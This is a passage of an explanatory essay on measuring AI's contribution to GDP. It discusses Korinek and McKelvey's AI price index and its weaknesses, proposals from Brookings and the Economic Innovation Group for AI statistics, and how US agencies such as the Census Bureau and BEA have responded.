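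In *Measuring AI*, Coyle describes the same difficulty with British telecoms. Operators charge more per byte for calls and texts than for other data. The price index falls sharply if statisticians weight the services by bytes, but only modestly if they weight them by revenue. Coyle thinks neither weighting is right, because customers care about what the bytes contain.

### Objections to "AI GDP"

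Korinek and McKelvey raise the main objection to their own measure of quality, which is that it comes from benchmarks and nobody knows how closely benchmark scores track economic value. Many people use a powerful model for simple tasks and would hardly notice a better one.

Suppose that next year the tax advisers again pay $50 for AI and sell the same advice for $200, but the price index implies that their $50 buys 16 times as much AI. At last year's prices, they have used $800 of AI to produce $200 of advice, so their real value added is −$600. The AI developer's real value added rises by as much as the advisers' falls, so real GDP doesn't change. Either the advice has improved in ways that its price doesn't reflect, or the index is counting AI that the advisers had no use for. A statistician could find out which by measuring the quality of the advice, but not by examining the AI more closely.

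The $31 trillion is roughly what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices, but customers would have bought only a tiny fraction of it at those prices. Their actual spending was closer to the $251 billion.

Another weakness of the price index is that it is based on what customers pay, while the spending figures are based on the cost of computing. Combining them assumes that AI companies' profit margins stayed about the same. Korinek and McKelvey think the margins were fairly stable but admit that they have little data on them.

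The case for large corrections is reasonable, since official price indices understated for years how fast computer chips were improving, and American statisticians were slow to include mobile phones in their price index. But economists who looked for a large hidden effect of the internet on productivity found that the mismeasurement was real but too small to explain slow growth. Korinek and McKelvey accept this, and don't claim that AI is distorting GDP much today. They calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed into final goods, and they call this an upper bound. They expect the gap to grow if AI starts to replace human labour rather than assist it, since human time would then no longer limit what the technology can add.

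Their spending and computing figures would be useful even to someone who rejects the price index. They could form part of a **satellite account**, a separate table that is consistent with the national accounts and brings together one activity otherwise spread across many industries. BEA has already published one for the digital economy. A satellite account for AI would leave GDP unchanged and show how much of the $251 billion the official figures already include under software, research and cloud computing.

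### Proposals for US statistics

Brookings' *Counting AI*, by Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index based on usage data that AI companies already collect. The index would convert each company's token counts into a common unit and report them by industry and region. Over a longer period, the paper recommends that BEA give AI investment and AI services their own lines and develop a satellite account for what AI does in the home. It also recommends that statisticians subtract hidden costs such as security breaches and harm to copyright holders.

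Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, starts from the surveys and records the government already has. Estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2025 ranged from 9% to 78%, so he puts consistent questions high on his list of eleven recommendations.

| | Brookings | Goldschlag |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | AI companies' token counts | Government surveys and employment records |
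| Main new figure | AI use by industry and region, close to real time | Hiring and departures by occupation, at firms that use AI and firms that don't |
| Change to the national accounts | Separate lines for AI, and new satellite accounts | None directly |

Token counts would be available quickly, but they aren't a stable unit. Answers to benchmark questions grew 2.2 times longer each year. At that rate, the index would more than double annually even if people asked the same questions. Goldschlag also doubts that AI companies know which industry their customers belong to. He would have the companies share customer records with statistical agencies, which could match the records to their own lists of firms under strict privacy rules. That plan seems more workable, though the companies would have to agree to it.

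Agencies have adopted the easier proposals. The Census Bureau has widened its question on AI use, and it ran a second set of detailed AI questions in late 2025 and early 2026. National accountants most need the bureau's planned figures on firms' AI spending, because these would show AI as something one industry buys from another. Washington State now requires employers to report each worker's occupation, which Goldschlag would like to see nationally. The federal government also plans a research hub on AI and the workforce. In June 2026, Goldschlag was still recommending annual AI questions in the larger business survey and links between firms' AI use and their employment records.

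BEA has moved more slowly on the accounts themselves. *Measuring AI in the U.S. Economy* (New Space Economy, 2026), a summary of three BEA working papers, reports that the agency's economists found no separate line for the production or use of AI in the American accounts. AI appears under software, research, chips and services. The economists' early models link heavier use of AI in an industry to higher productivity, less labour and lower prices, but industries that adopt AI early may already have differed in those ways. BEA lists AI among its research projects under the heading "Super Intelligence".
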